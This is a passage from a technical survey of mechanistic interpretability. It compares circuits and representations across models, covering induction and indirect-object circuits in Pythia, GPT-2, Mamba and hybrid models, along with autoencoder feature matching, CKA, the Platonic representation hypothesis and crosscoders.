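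The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed, even though individual heads changed. In the 160-million-weight model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Tigges and colleagues saw a similar change in successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Late in training, head 9 of layer 5 lost this behaviour just as head 0 of layer 11 became better at it.

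Within a single model, a head's role can therefore differ from what its origin would suggest. Head 6 of layer 4 had been a name mover but stopped being one, while other heads that had not developed from it did that job. A list of head numbers from one point in training may be out of date later, even if the description of the algorithm still applies.

This evidence is strongest for the broad algorithm. When the share is just over 50%, heads of other kinds could produce almost half of the effect at a step. Tigges and colleagues also used a lenient criterion for the first step, counting any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score. The parts of the algorithm they did not measure could have changed without affecting their results.

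The circuits did differ between models. The 160-million-weight Pythia model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, although larger Pythia models had them. It presumably used induction heads for the first step instead, since they can provide the same information.

Copy suppression heads lower the score of a word that has already appeared in the text and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small, they lower the score of the correct name, which makes the answer worse. In Pythia, both names are already strong candidates when the information reaches these heads, so they mainly suppress the name that appears more often, which is the wrong one. As far as Tigges and colleagues could tell, the heads work in the same general way in both models but have opposite effects on the task. A researcher who knew only GPT-2 small might remove these heads from Pythia expecting better answers and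 get worse ones.

Tigges and colleagues concluded that circuits found in small models can be informative about larger ones. This is reasonable for simple tasks within the Pythia family, the only one they studied. They acknowledge that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms.

### Is the same function enough?

One could object that the functional axis of Trott's scheme is sufficient. If two circuits do the same job, it may not matter when they appeared, where they are or how they connect to other components. An engineer who wants to know whether a model can repeat a random sequence does not need the other four axes.

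Trott agrees that function is the minimum standard, and probably the only one that two circuits must meet to count as implementing the same function. He defends the other axes as ways to describe similarities and differences between circuits. If two circuits with the same function also develop at the same time and have similar connections, researchers can be more confident that they have found the same thing. If the circuits differ on these other axes, researchers can ask whether a difference in the models' design explains it.

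This reply is sound, but its concession is larger than necessary. An engineer who knew only the function of a model's previous-token heads could not tell whether disabling them would stop its induction heads from working. That depends on the relational axis, and the answer may be different for GPT-2 and a model that uses the standard circuit.

"Function" can also mean a head's attention pattern, its effect on the next token or its contribution to a whole task, and two heads can match in one of these senses but not another. The copy suppression heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia have the same function if it means suppressing words that have already appeared, but not if it means helping the model choose the right name. Two researchers could therefore agree that having the same function is enough to make heads the same, and still disagree about whether these heads are.

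Trott also argues that researchers would still need a way to describe how circuits resemble one another even if software could find the circuits in every new model, though they might not need to generalise from old ones. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues left Pythia's two largest models out of their circuit search because searching them required too much computing power. More efficient searches would solve that problem, but researchers would still have to decide which similarities justify giving two circuits the same name.

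## The same circuit name in transformers and state space models

GPT-2 and Pythia differ in size and training, but both are transformers, so an induction head in either one is an attention head. Mamba, a language model architecture from 2023, has no attention heads. It is a state space model, which carries information about earlier text forward in a fixed-size state instead of attending back to the text. Researchers nevertheless report induction circuits in Mamba.

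"Induction" can't refer to a type of component here. It might mean only that both models continue repeated sequences, which is a claim about role. It might also mean that they do so by the same steps using different parts, but that claim about mechanism is much harder to establish.

### How a state space layer works

A transformer stores information about every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A Mamba layer has to fit whatever it will need later into its running state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, set out what the layer does with each token:

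1. Expand the token's vector into a longer list of numbers, called channels, and make a second list to use as a gate.
2. Blend each channel with its own values at the few tokens before. This is the short convolution. It normally spans four tokens, including the current one, and its blending weights stay the same whatever the text.
3. Apply a non-linear function.
4. Update the running state by keeping part of the old state and adding something from the current token.
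5. Read an output from the state.
6. Multiply the output by the gate, convert it back to the original length and add it to the token's vector.

For a single channel, steps 4 and 5 are:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ
yₜ = Cₜhₜ + Dxₜ

Here xₜ is the channel's value at token t after step 3, hₜ is the state (a short list of numbers) and yₜ is the output. A sets how much of the old state to keep, B sets how to write the new value into the state, and C sets how to read the result from it. D passes some of the input straight to the output. The layer computes new values of A, B and C for each token, so it can store a name and ignore a comma.

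A and B both depend on a quantity called the time step, Δ. In the simplest case, A is e^(−Δ) and B is Δ. Suppose the state is 2 and the new input is 1. If Δ is 0.1, the new state is 0.905 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.91, so little has changed. If Δ is 3, the new state is 0.05 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 3.1, and only 0.1 of that comes from the old state.

Information can therefore reach later tokens through the convolution, over a distance of up to three tokens, or through the state, over any distance. The influence of token s on the output at a later token t, through the state, has the weight:

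CₜAₜAₜ₋₁…Aₛ₊₁Bₛ

Mamba's closest equivalent to an attention weight is the product of C, the As and B. B works a little like a key and C like a query, while the product of the As makes old tokens fade. Researchers use these weights to draw "attention patterns" for Mamba. They also speak of its "heads", which in the newer Mamba-2 are groups of channels that share one time step (Jiang and Zhang, 2026, *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*).

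### One induction example in both architectures

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. They are a different team from the one that mapped the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The two models are similar in size, divide text into the same tokens and were trained on the same text. Mamba-130M has 24 layers, numbered from 0, and Pythia-160M has 12.

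To find Mamba's induction circuit, Wang and colleagues used path patching on random sequences in which a pair of tokens appeared and the first token of the pair later appeared again. In terms of the earlier example, the text would be "Mr Dursley was", then some other words, then "Mr". They worked backwards from the prediction:

1. They replaced one layer's running state just before the second "Mr" with the state from a text that had another word in place of "Dursley". In layer 17, this lowered the score of "Dursley" by 8 to 10 points, depending on the distance between the two "Mr"s. Layer 20 had a smaller effect, of at most 2 points.
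2. They replaced the output of layer 17's convolution at one position at a time. The only position that mattered much was "was", the token after "Dursley".
3. They replaced what went into that convolution. Changing either "Mr" or "Dursley" lowered the score by 8 to 15 points.

The table compares the resulting circuit with the standard one in transformers.

| Step | Transformer | Mamba-130M |
|---|---|---|
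| Link the two words | A previous-token head copies "Mr" to the position of "Dursley" | Layer 17's convolution blends "Mr" and "Dursley" at the position of "was" |
| Keep the link | In the vector at "Dursley" | In layer 17's running state |
| Look it up at the second "Mr" | An induction head in a later layer attends to "Dursley" | Layer 17 reads its state |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the two architectures implement the same algorithm, except that Mamba stores the pair one token late, which they call "off-by-one". They don't know why this happens, given that the convolution already has access to both words at "Dursley". They saw the same delay in an early look at the indirect-object task.

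These interventions are evidence that the two circuits share a role and, in broad outline, a mechanism, which links neighbouring tokens and then looks up the link. The outline is incomplete, because at the two longest distances, replacing the state of layer 12, which is not in the circuit, had a larger effect than replacing that of layer 20. All the new experiments were also on Mamba, and the transformer half of the comparison came from earlier research. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the circuits only qualitatively.

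The circuits also differ at a finer level. A transformer needs two layers for induction, while Mamba links adjacent tokens and does the lookup within one layer. Someone searching Mamba's earlier layers for a counterpart of the previous-token head might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model does not perform induction.

### Where models store the pair

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, came close to drawing that conclusion. They trained small models of several architectures on associative recall, in which a model reads key-value pairs such as "K 4 R 7 M 2", then a key, "R", and has to answer with its value, "7".

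They replaced the key with a different token, which removed the information needed to answer. Then they restored the original vector at one position, just before the second layer, and checked whether the model recovered. If restoring the value's position helps, the first layer must have copied the key there, as a previous-token head does. If restoring the query's position helps, the first layer has already looked up the answer. The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for the largest models. The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, and DeltaNet is another recurrent architecture.

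| Architecture | Original text | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100 | 4.8 | 100 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |

On this evidence, transformers and Based perform induction, while Mamba and DeltaNet do what Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval. But after intervening inside Mamba's layers, they concluded that Mamba also performs induction, because it links the key and value and then looks up the pair. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to any useful degree, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the token after the value (M in the example).

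Wang and colleagues found the same one-token delay in models trained separately on an artificial task, so the delay is unlikely to be an accident of one model. Arora and colleagues reached two different conclusions about Mamba because they measured first between layers and then within them. Mamba's behaviour was the same in both cases.

Olsson and colleagues' modified transformers also perform both steps of induction, linking and lookup, in a single layer, so the difference between one-layer and two-layer induction does not match the division between transformers and state space models. The modified transformers blend each key with the one before it, which is in effect a convolution two tokens wide.

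Mamba can also learn the two-layer version. On associative recall, it failed completely when Arora and colleagues removed its convolution or made it only one token wide. A width of two was enough. At that width, the convolution cannot reach from the token after the value back to the key, so the delay is probably not essential. Mamba learned a harder task of theirs, in which a key and its value need not be adjacent, even without a convolution. In those models, restoring the value's position helped most, as in a transformer. Zhong and colleagues' arithmetic networks switched between the clock and pizza algorithms after a similarly modest change in design.

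Other researchers use "induction" for something weaker. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) assesses induction in Mamba by measuring how similar the running states are at matching positions in repeated text. High similarity is only a correlation, because the states might match just because the model has read the same tokens, whether or not it uses the states to predict what comes next.

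### The indirect-object task in Mamba

The indirect-object circuit is a harder test of whether a mechanism carries over, because it has many more parts than the induction circuit. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for its counterpart in Mamba-370M, which has 48 layers and is about 96% accurate on their version of the task. Their prompts use three names, as in "Anna, Tom and Sam went to the shop. Sam and Anna gave a book to", where the answer is "Tom".

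They found a bottleneck in layer 39. Removing the output of that layer or of layer 0 greatly reduced the probability of the right name. They also looked for small sets of layers that could do the task when no other layers could move task-relevant information between tokens. Layers 39 and 15 were in every such set, but layer 0 was in only 18% of them, so layer 0 seems to mostly process each token separately.

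Layer 39's convolution shifts each name one token forward before the state stores it, which is the same delay as before. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then changed what the state received by subtracting a name's average activity at the position after it and adding another name's. This gave the other name the higher score more than 95% of the time. The first three names in the sentence were interchangeable, but the fourth and fifth, which repeat earlier names, were much less compatible with them. Some earlier layer must therefore mark a name as a repeat.

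That mark resembles the signal from GPT-2 small's duplicate-token heads, and Mamba's layer 39 delivers a name to the end of the sentence, as GPT-2 small's name-mover heads do. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used interventions to establish what layer 39 contributes, but they did not work out what the earlier layers do or how the later ones turn layer 39's output into an answer. They also found no counterpart of the S-inhibition heads, which steer GPT-2 small away from the repeated name. Nobody has shown that the two models, which perform the same task, use the same steps between detecting a repeated name and choosing the other one.

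### Gather-and-aggregate heads

Both of these Mamba models are small. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied three larger models, the transformer Llama-3.1-8B and the state space models Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. They wanted to find out why state space models do badly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, even though they match transformers on other tests of knowledge.

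Bick and colleagues described a two-stage mechanism. A "gather" head condenses each answer option into its last token, and an "aggregate" head in a later layer uses those tokens to pick the right letter. In Llama, they kept the first 16 layers, a single gather head in the next layer and a single aggregate head in the one after that. This reduced model scored 66% on MMLU. Removing either head lowered the score to about 25%, the score expected from guessing.

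They also found heads with these roles in the state space models, and tested them by restricting which tokens each head could use. Gather heads could use only tokens from their own answer option, and aggregate heads could use only the options' last tokens. The restrictions did not reduce accuracy in any of the three models. These interventions are good evidence that the two-stage mechanism is sufficient in both architectures, at least for this exam.

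However, the heads were less effective in the state space models. They drew on neighbouring tokens as well as the right ones, and the models needed more of them. The reduced Llama model reached 98% of its score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%. When Bick and colleagues built a version of Llamba by training each layer separately to imitate Llama's, it scored only 33% on MMLU. Putting back Llama's own layer 17, which contains the aggregate heads, raised this to 50%, and few other replacements helped.

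Llamba is weaker evidence for convergence than Falcon-Mamba because its developers trained it to imitate Llama. Its gather and aggregate heads are in layers 16 and 17, the same layers as Llama's. Evidence that a state space model develops this mechanism on its own therefore has to come from Falcon-Mamba, whose heads are in layers 35 and 36 of 64.

Bick and colleagues thought their findings contradicted those of Arora and colleagues, and suggested that small models trained on artificial tasks might learn different mechanisms from full language models. Counting Mamba's convolution as a linking stage mostly removes the contradiction, because both studies then describe models that collect information locally and look it up later. But a gather head summarises a whole answer option, while a previous-token head or short convolution links adjacent tokens, so finding one in a model does not show that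 the model has the other.

### Matching features in Mamba and Pythia

Circuit studies cover one task at a time. Wang and colleagues also made a much broader comparison using sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a network's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained one for every layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, each with 24,576 features, and ran both models on a million tokens of text. For each Pythia feature i, they found the Mamba feature j whose activity correlated with it most closely:

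rᵢ = maxⱼ corr(pᵢ, mⱼ)

Here pᵢ and mⱼ are the two features' activity across all the tokens. The average was 0.74. To interpret this, they repeated the search in other settings:

| What they compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features from a second autoencoder trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Features of a Pythia model with a different random seed | 0.76 |
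| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |

Individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba, unlike autoencoder features, showed almost no similarity. For features, changing the architecture as well as the seed seems to reduce their similarity very little. Even two autoencoders trained on the same model don't agree perfectly, so some of the mismatch with Mamba comes from the autoencoders. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, though, because it has twice as many layers as Pythia. Each Pythia feature therefore had about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba, against 295,000 in the other Pythia model.

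More than 30% of Pythia's features had a Mamba match scoring above 0.95, but most of these were simple, such as a feature for a single punctuation mark. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's layer 5 would most likely match one near Mamba's layer 10. The results were similar but slightly weaker for RWKV, another recurrent architecture.

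All of this evidence is correlational, so it shows that the two models represent many of the same things, but not that they use them in the same way. Olah and colleagues' original test of universality also required the features to have matching connections, which this method does not measure.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, reported an even closer match. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens from Wikipedia. They recorded only whether each feature was active, and scored pairs by their Jaccard similarity:

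J = (tokens on which both are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active)

For 12,285 of Mamba's 12,288 features (99.98%), the best match in Pythia scored above 0.35. Nagaraj and colleagues call these features "aligned" and describe the two models' feature geometry as nearly identical.

The scores do not support this. No pair scored higher than 0.41, so even the best-matched features were active together on less than half of the tokens on which either was active. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold after seeing the distribution, and they did not calculate what unrelated features would score, which depends heavily on how often the features are active. Two unrelated features that were each active on 1% of tokens would score about 0.005, but if each were active on 58% of tokens, they would score about 0.41. Without this baseline, the 99.98% is weak evidence even of shared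 features, and it does not show that they have the same role or mechanism.

The autoencoders also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that this gives each Mamba feature more possible matches and may force Mamba's autoencoder to combine unrelated things in one feature. They describe a Mamba feature that responds to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capital letters in foreign words. Its closest match in Pythia responds only to line breaks after times in tables. They attribute the difference to Mamba's limited state, but the smaller autoencoder could explain it equally well.

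*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) had to withdraw a comparison for a related reason. It originally counted 283 selective features in a small Mamba model and 170 in a transformer, using autoencoders whose inputs differed greatly in size. With matched autoencoders, the counts were 115 and 20, which raised the ratio from about 1.7 to nearly 6.

### "State resets" and "state sinks"

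Of the three Mamba features that fell below the threshold, one responds to the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and the one with the worst match responds to slashes in web addresses. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that such features trigger "state resets", which clear Mamba's running state at a boundary in the text.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, because a large time step would do that. But they did not measure the time step at these tokens or remove the features to see whether the state changed, so for now "state reset" describes only when the features are active.

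Two better-studied phenomena have similar names but different causes. Transformers often direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, which researchers call an attention sink. Jiang and Zhang describe a "state sink" in Mamba, where the time step is unusually large at boundary tokens such as the start of the text and line breaks. In a transformer, each head's attention weights must add up to one, so they can't all be low even when no token is useful. Mamba's time steps don't have to add up to a fixed total.

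Jiang and Zhang then tested whether the components that show the state sink are the ones that matter. In the largest Mamba-2 model they studied, they identified 254 heads that respond specifically to the start of the text. Disabling these heads badly damaged predictions just after it. But so did disabling another set that shared only 13 heads with the first. Changing the time step of the original heads altered the model's error by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing their output altered it by 1.5 to 7.3. (A rise of 0.16 nats means that the probability of the right token typically falls by about 15%, and a rise of 1.5 that it falls by 78%.)

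Without the heads, the model could no longer find a fact hidden in about a thousand tokens of text. But the large time step that gave the state sink its name accounts for little of their importance. The same could be true of a "state reset" feature.

### Hybrid models

Many recent language models combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers, so researchers can compare the two within one model. When Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads in the hybrid Zamba2-7B, its MMLU score fell from 64% to 35%, although its recurrent layers were untouched. Aggregation apparently took place in the attention layers. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) went further and concluded that the recurrent layers of hybrids contribute nothing to retrieval, because retrieval fails without attention and 15% of the attention heads are enough to keep it nearly perfect.

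These results show that attention is necessary, but recurrent layers can still help to direct it. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrids a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. They ran the model on two prompts that asked about different keys, then copied the output of the recurrent layers just before the crucial attention layer from the first run into the second. In Qwen3.5-9B, the second run then answered the first prompt's question at least 97% of the time. The recurrent layers had built the query, and attention used it to look up the value.

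Removing the same recurrent layers left the model's accuracy at 100% on the main version of the task, because later layers compensated. A researcher who only tested removal would have missed the recurrent layers' role.

Zeng and colleagues then moved the query-building layers between Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0. The two models were trained independently, and their recurrent layers update their states by different rules (Granite's are Mamba-2 layers). The models also encode information differently, so the team fitted linear maps to translate between them, but did not retrain either model. As a control, the team replaced the layers with a linear map alone.

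| Layers taken from | Inserted into | Accuracy with layers removed | Accuracy with linear map only | Accuracy with other model's layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite 4.0-1B | 1% | 24% | 92% |
| Granite 4.0-1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.0-7B | 0% | 14% | 94% |
| Granite 4.0-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 30% | 46% |

This is unusually strong evidence of a shared role, since one model's layers can do the job of the other's. Anatomists have no comparable test for area 32. The exception was the transfer from Granite 4.0-7B to Qwen3.5-9B. With its own layers, that second model would have scored 75% at the point where Zeng and colleagues measured it. Granite 4.0-7B splits the work between two groups of recurrent layers with attention in between, so its layers may not fit a model that mainly uses one group. The successful swaps don't show that the layers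 build the query by the same internal steps. Both models are hybrids, so the experiment matches one kind of recurrent layer with another, not with attention.

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) tested twelve models, including both ordinary transformers and hybrids. Their questions needed two steps. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office, the model has to find "Alice" before it can find the ball's location. They moved the vector at the last token into a different story, in which Alice was in the garden. The model should favour "office" if the vector already contained the answer, but "garden" if it contained only "Alice", because the model would then have to get her location from the new story.

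In every model, the vector carried "Alice" until it reached an attention layer that converted it into the answer. This is expected in ordinary transformers, where every layer has attention, but more informative in Nemotron-H, a hybrid in which only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention. Those four layers accounted for 95% of the conversion on one task and 86% on another. The interventions therefore support a shared role for attention in transformers and hybrids, although in hybrids that alternate attention and recurrent layers, the recurrent layers help carry "Alice" forward.

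Researchers disagree about whether the recurrent layers can also look things up. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) kept either the attention layers' memory of a text or the recurrent state, reset the other, and concluded that the recurrent state is not an addressable memory for retrieval. But when Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, the answer shifted towards that fact in four of seven hybrids.

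The two findings may be compatible, because the shift was modest. It multiplied the odds of the new answer by between 1.3 and 2.7, which would raise a probability of 10% to about 23% at most. So the state may influence an answer even if it can't supply one alone. Neither architecture nor training explained which hybrids could use their state in this way, so researchers would have to test each model.

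## Matching features and representations without names

Researchers who search for induction heads can find only what their test detects. Others ignore names, run two networks on the same inputs and look for similar activity, much as brain researchers match connectivity fingerprints. This avoids confusing different things that share a name, but researchers still have to work out what a match is evidence of.

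### Correlating individual neurons

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked whether networks that perform equally well have learned the same features. They trained four image networks of the same design from different random weights, and all four were about 59% accurate. They then matched each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another whose activity correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, these correlations ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so the networks shared many features but each also had some of its own.

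When Li and colleagues required every unit to have a different partner, many of the weaker matches became much worse. The researchers suggest that networks may divide the same information among different numbers of units. If one network uses six units to represent faces and another uses five, one of the six will have no face unit left to pair with, even though both networks represent faces.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, made a similar comparison between five GPT-2 models that differed only in random seed, using 100 million tokens of text. They scored each neuron by its "excess correlation":

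excess = average best correlation with a neuron − average best correlation with a random mixture of neurons

Both averages are over the four other models. The second term is a baseline. If neurons matched no better than random mixtures of neurons, individual neurons would not be special as units. A neuron whose best matches averaged 0.8, with a baseline of 0.2, would have an excess of 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that no principle determines the threshold.

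Only 1.23% of neurons passed in GPT-2 medium, 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Many of these neurons had a clear meaning. Some were active on a single word, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet had their own neuron. A model can spread one feature over many neurons, so the low percentages don't show that the models represent mostly different things. In the comparison of Pythia with Mamba, autoencoder features matched far better than neurons did.

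*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing universal neurons significantly increased a model's error, so these neurons matter in their own models. But as with the matched features in Pythia and Mamba, the correlations don't show that matched neurons have the same role.

### Centred kernel alignment

Because features can be spread over many neurons, researchers often compare whole layers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers treat the same inputs as similar. Its simplest form is:

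CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X is a table of one layer's activity, with a row for each input, a column for each unit, and each column's average subtracted. Y is the same for the other layer. YᵀX multiplies the activity of every unit in one layer by the activity of every unit in the other and adds up the products over the inputs. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Scores run from 0 to 1. Reordering or rotating the units does not change them, which is useful because the order of units is arbitrary.

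For example, network A might have one unit for the kind of animal in a picture and another for its size, while network B has a unit only for the kind.

| Picture | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cat | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Small cat | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Large dog | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Small dog | −3 | −1 | −3 |

Multiplying B's unit by A's first unit and adding up the products gives 36. Doing the same with A's second unit gives 0. The numerator is therefore 36² = 1,296, and the denominator is √(36² + 4²) × 36, or about 1,304. The CKA is 0.99, even though B has no information about size. Size contributes little to the score because A's second unit varies less than its first.

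Two networks can have a perfect score and still use their information differently. Suppose network C has the same two units as A, so their CKA is 1. If A's next layer takes input only from the first unit and C's only from the second, A sorts the pictures by kind and C sorts them by size.

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer in one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the one at the same depth. CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and methods based on canonical correlation, an older technique, at most 15.1%. CKA therefore detects something consistent, but finding the corresponding layer in a network of identical design is much easier than showing that two layers work the same way.

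They also found that the similarity came mainly from the few patterns that vary most. In the last hidden layer of networks that sort pictures into ten classes, the shared part had about ten dimensions. Much of the score there may simply reflect that both networks separate the ten classes.

Low scores are also ambiguous. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared networks trained on the same tasks and found that CKA grouped them by architecture. Two networks might therefore score low because their architectures arrange activity differently, even if they solve the task the same way.

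### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used such measures to support their proposal that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's theory of an ideal reality behind what we perceive. They gave three reasons to expect this convergence. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger networks are better able to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

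Their main evidence compares models that have only seen images with models that have only read text. They used Wikipedia images and their captions:

1. For each image, find the ten other images that the vision model represents most similarly.
2. For its caption, find the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly.
3. Calculate what share of the ten neighbours are the same, and average this over all the images.

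Better language models scored higher with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this indicates strong or poor alignment. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, so the similarity is well above chance but far from complete.

They also acknowledge that an image and its caption contain different information, that specialised systems might not converge, and that developers may be steering models towards human-like representations. If models are becoming more alike because developers use similar designs and data, their convergence can be explained without a shared model of reality.

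### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can score higher on similarity measures even when there is no real similarity. With a fixed number of inputs, CKA between unrelated layers rises as the layers get wider. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so a high score by chance is more likely. There are 144 pairs for two 12-layer models and 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

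To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right images, then repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. They did this many times and took a high score that chance would rarely exceed, usually the 95th percentile, as the threshold τ. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is:

corrected score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

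Here s is the original score. If s is 0.40, the corrected score is 0.14 when τ is 0.30 and 0 when τ is 0.45.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are increasingly alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in the overall arrangement of inputs or the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Their statement that corrected CKA shows "no systematic increase" with model size is a little strong, given the remaining correlation of 0.45, but the contrast between the two measures is clear.

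Other re-tests narrow the claim further. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that performance and similarity are linked only when similarity is measured by shared neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the link weakened as the number of image–caption pairs increased from 1,024 towards a million. This may be because neighbours in a small collection are only loosely similar. A church's nearest neighbours among a thousand pictures might be any buildings, but among a million they might be churches of the same style, so matching them requires agreement on finer distinctions.

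*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) required models to agree on how similar the inputs were, not just on which ones were related. As the requirement became stricter, the corrected scores fell almost to zero. Another test of agreement beyond close neighbours links all the inputs into a tree with the shortest possible total length and counts the links that two models share. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but did not clearly increase with model size.

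The remaining evidence supports a rough match between the models in which things they represent as similar. This is still interesting because the models learned from different kinds of data.

### Crosscoders

A similarity score is a single number, so it doesn't show which features two models share. A crosscoder can. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activity of two models at once. For each piece of text, it produces one list of active features, and it uses that list to rebuild the activity of both models:

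hᴬ ≈ Σ fⱼdⱼᴬ + bᴬ,  hᴮ ≈ Σ fⱼdⱼᴮ + bᴮ

Here fⱼ is the activation of feature j, dⱼᴬ and dⱼᴮ are the vectors it contributes in models A and B, and the b terms are constants. If a feature helps rebuild only B, its vector in A should have zero length. Researchers therefore treated a feature as specific to one model if its vector in the other had almost no length.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this inference can be wrong. They compared the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B with the version fine-tuned for chat. The original kind of crosscoder keeps few features active by adding a penalty for each one:

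penalty = fⱼ(‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖)

This can make shared features look specific to the chat model in two ways. If a concept is present but weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base vector to zero. The crosscoder can also split one concept into two features, one for each model. Suppose a concept has an activity of 1 and a vector of length 1 in both models. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 whether the crosscoder uses one shared feature or two separate ones, so it does not favor the shared feature.

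Minder and colleagues checked the 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model by measuring how well each could explain the base model's activity. Most were not specific to the chat model. They then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features instead of penalising their lengths. Splitting a concept in two now uses two of the allowed active features, and most of the features that seemed chat-specific in this crosscoder passed the check.

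They also tested the features by adding the chat features to the base model's activity, passing the result through the chat model's remaining layers and comparing the resulting predictions with the chat model's own. In the new crosscoder, the half of the tested features ranked most chat-specific removed 50% of the difference near the start of replies, compared with 6% for the other half. In the original crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the features that removed the most difference. Even using all the features removed only 59% of the difference over full replies, so both crosscoders missed much of what separates the models.

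Because the chat model descends from the base model, these errors made inherited features look new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the improved crosscoder still can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to models with different architectures. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. All four are transformers, so their architectures differ less than those of a transformer and Mamba. To make differences between the models easier to find, they reserved some of the crosscoder's features for each model and let the models share the rest.

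Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this design on artificial data for which they knew the right answers. It found more of the features that only one model had, but it usually also produced more false positives, including shared features misclassified as exclusive. They consider this trade-off good for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than a false alarm. The trade-off is worse for someone who wants to know how much two models have in common.

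The researchers found features exclusive to one model, including one in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening these features changed the models' answers as expected. They also found a feature like Qwen's in the DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built that model on the base version of Qwen3-8B, so the two features may share an origin.

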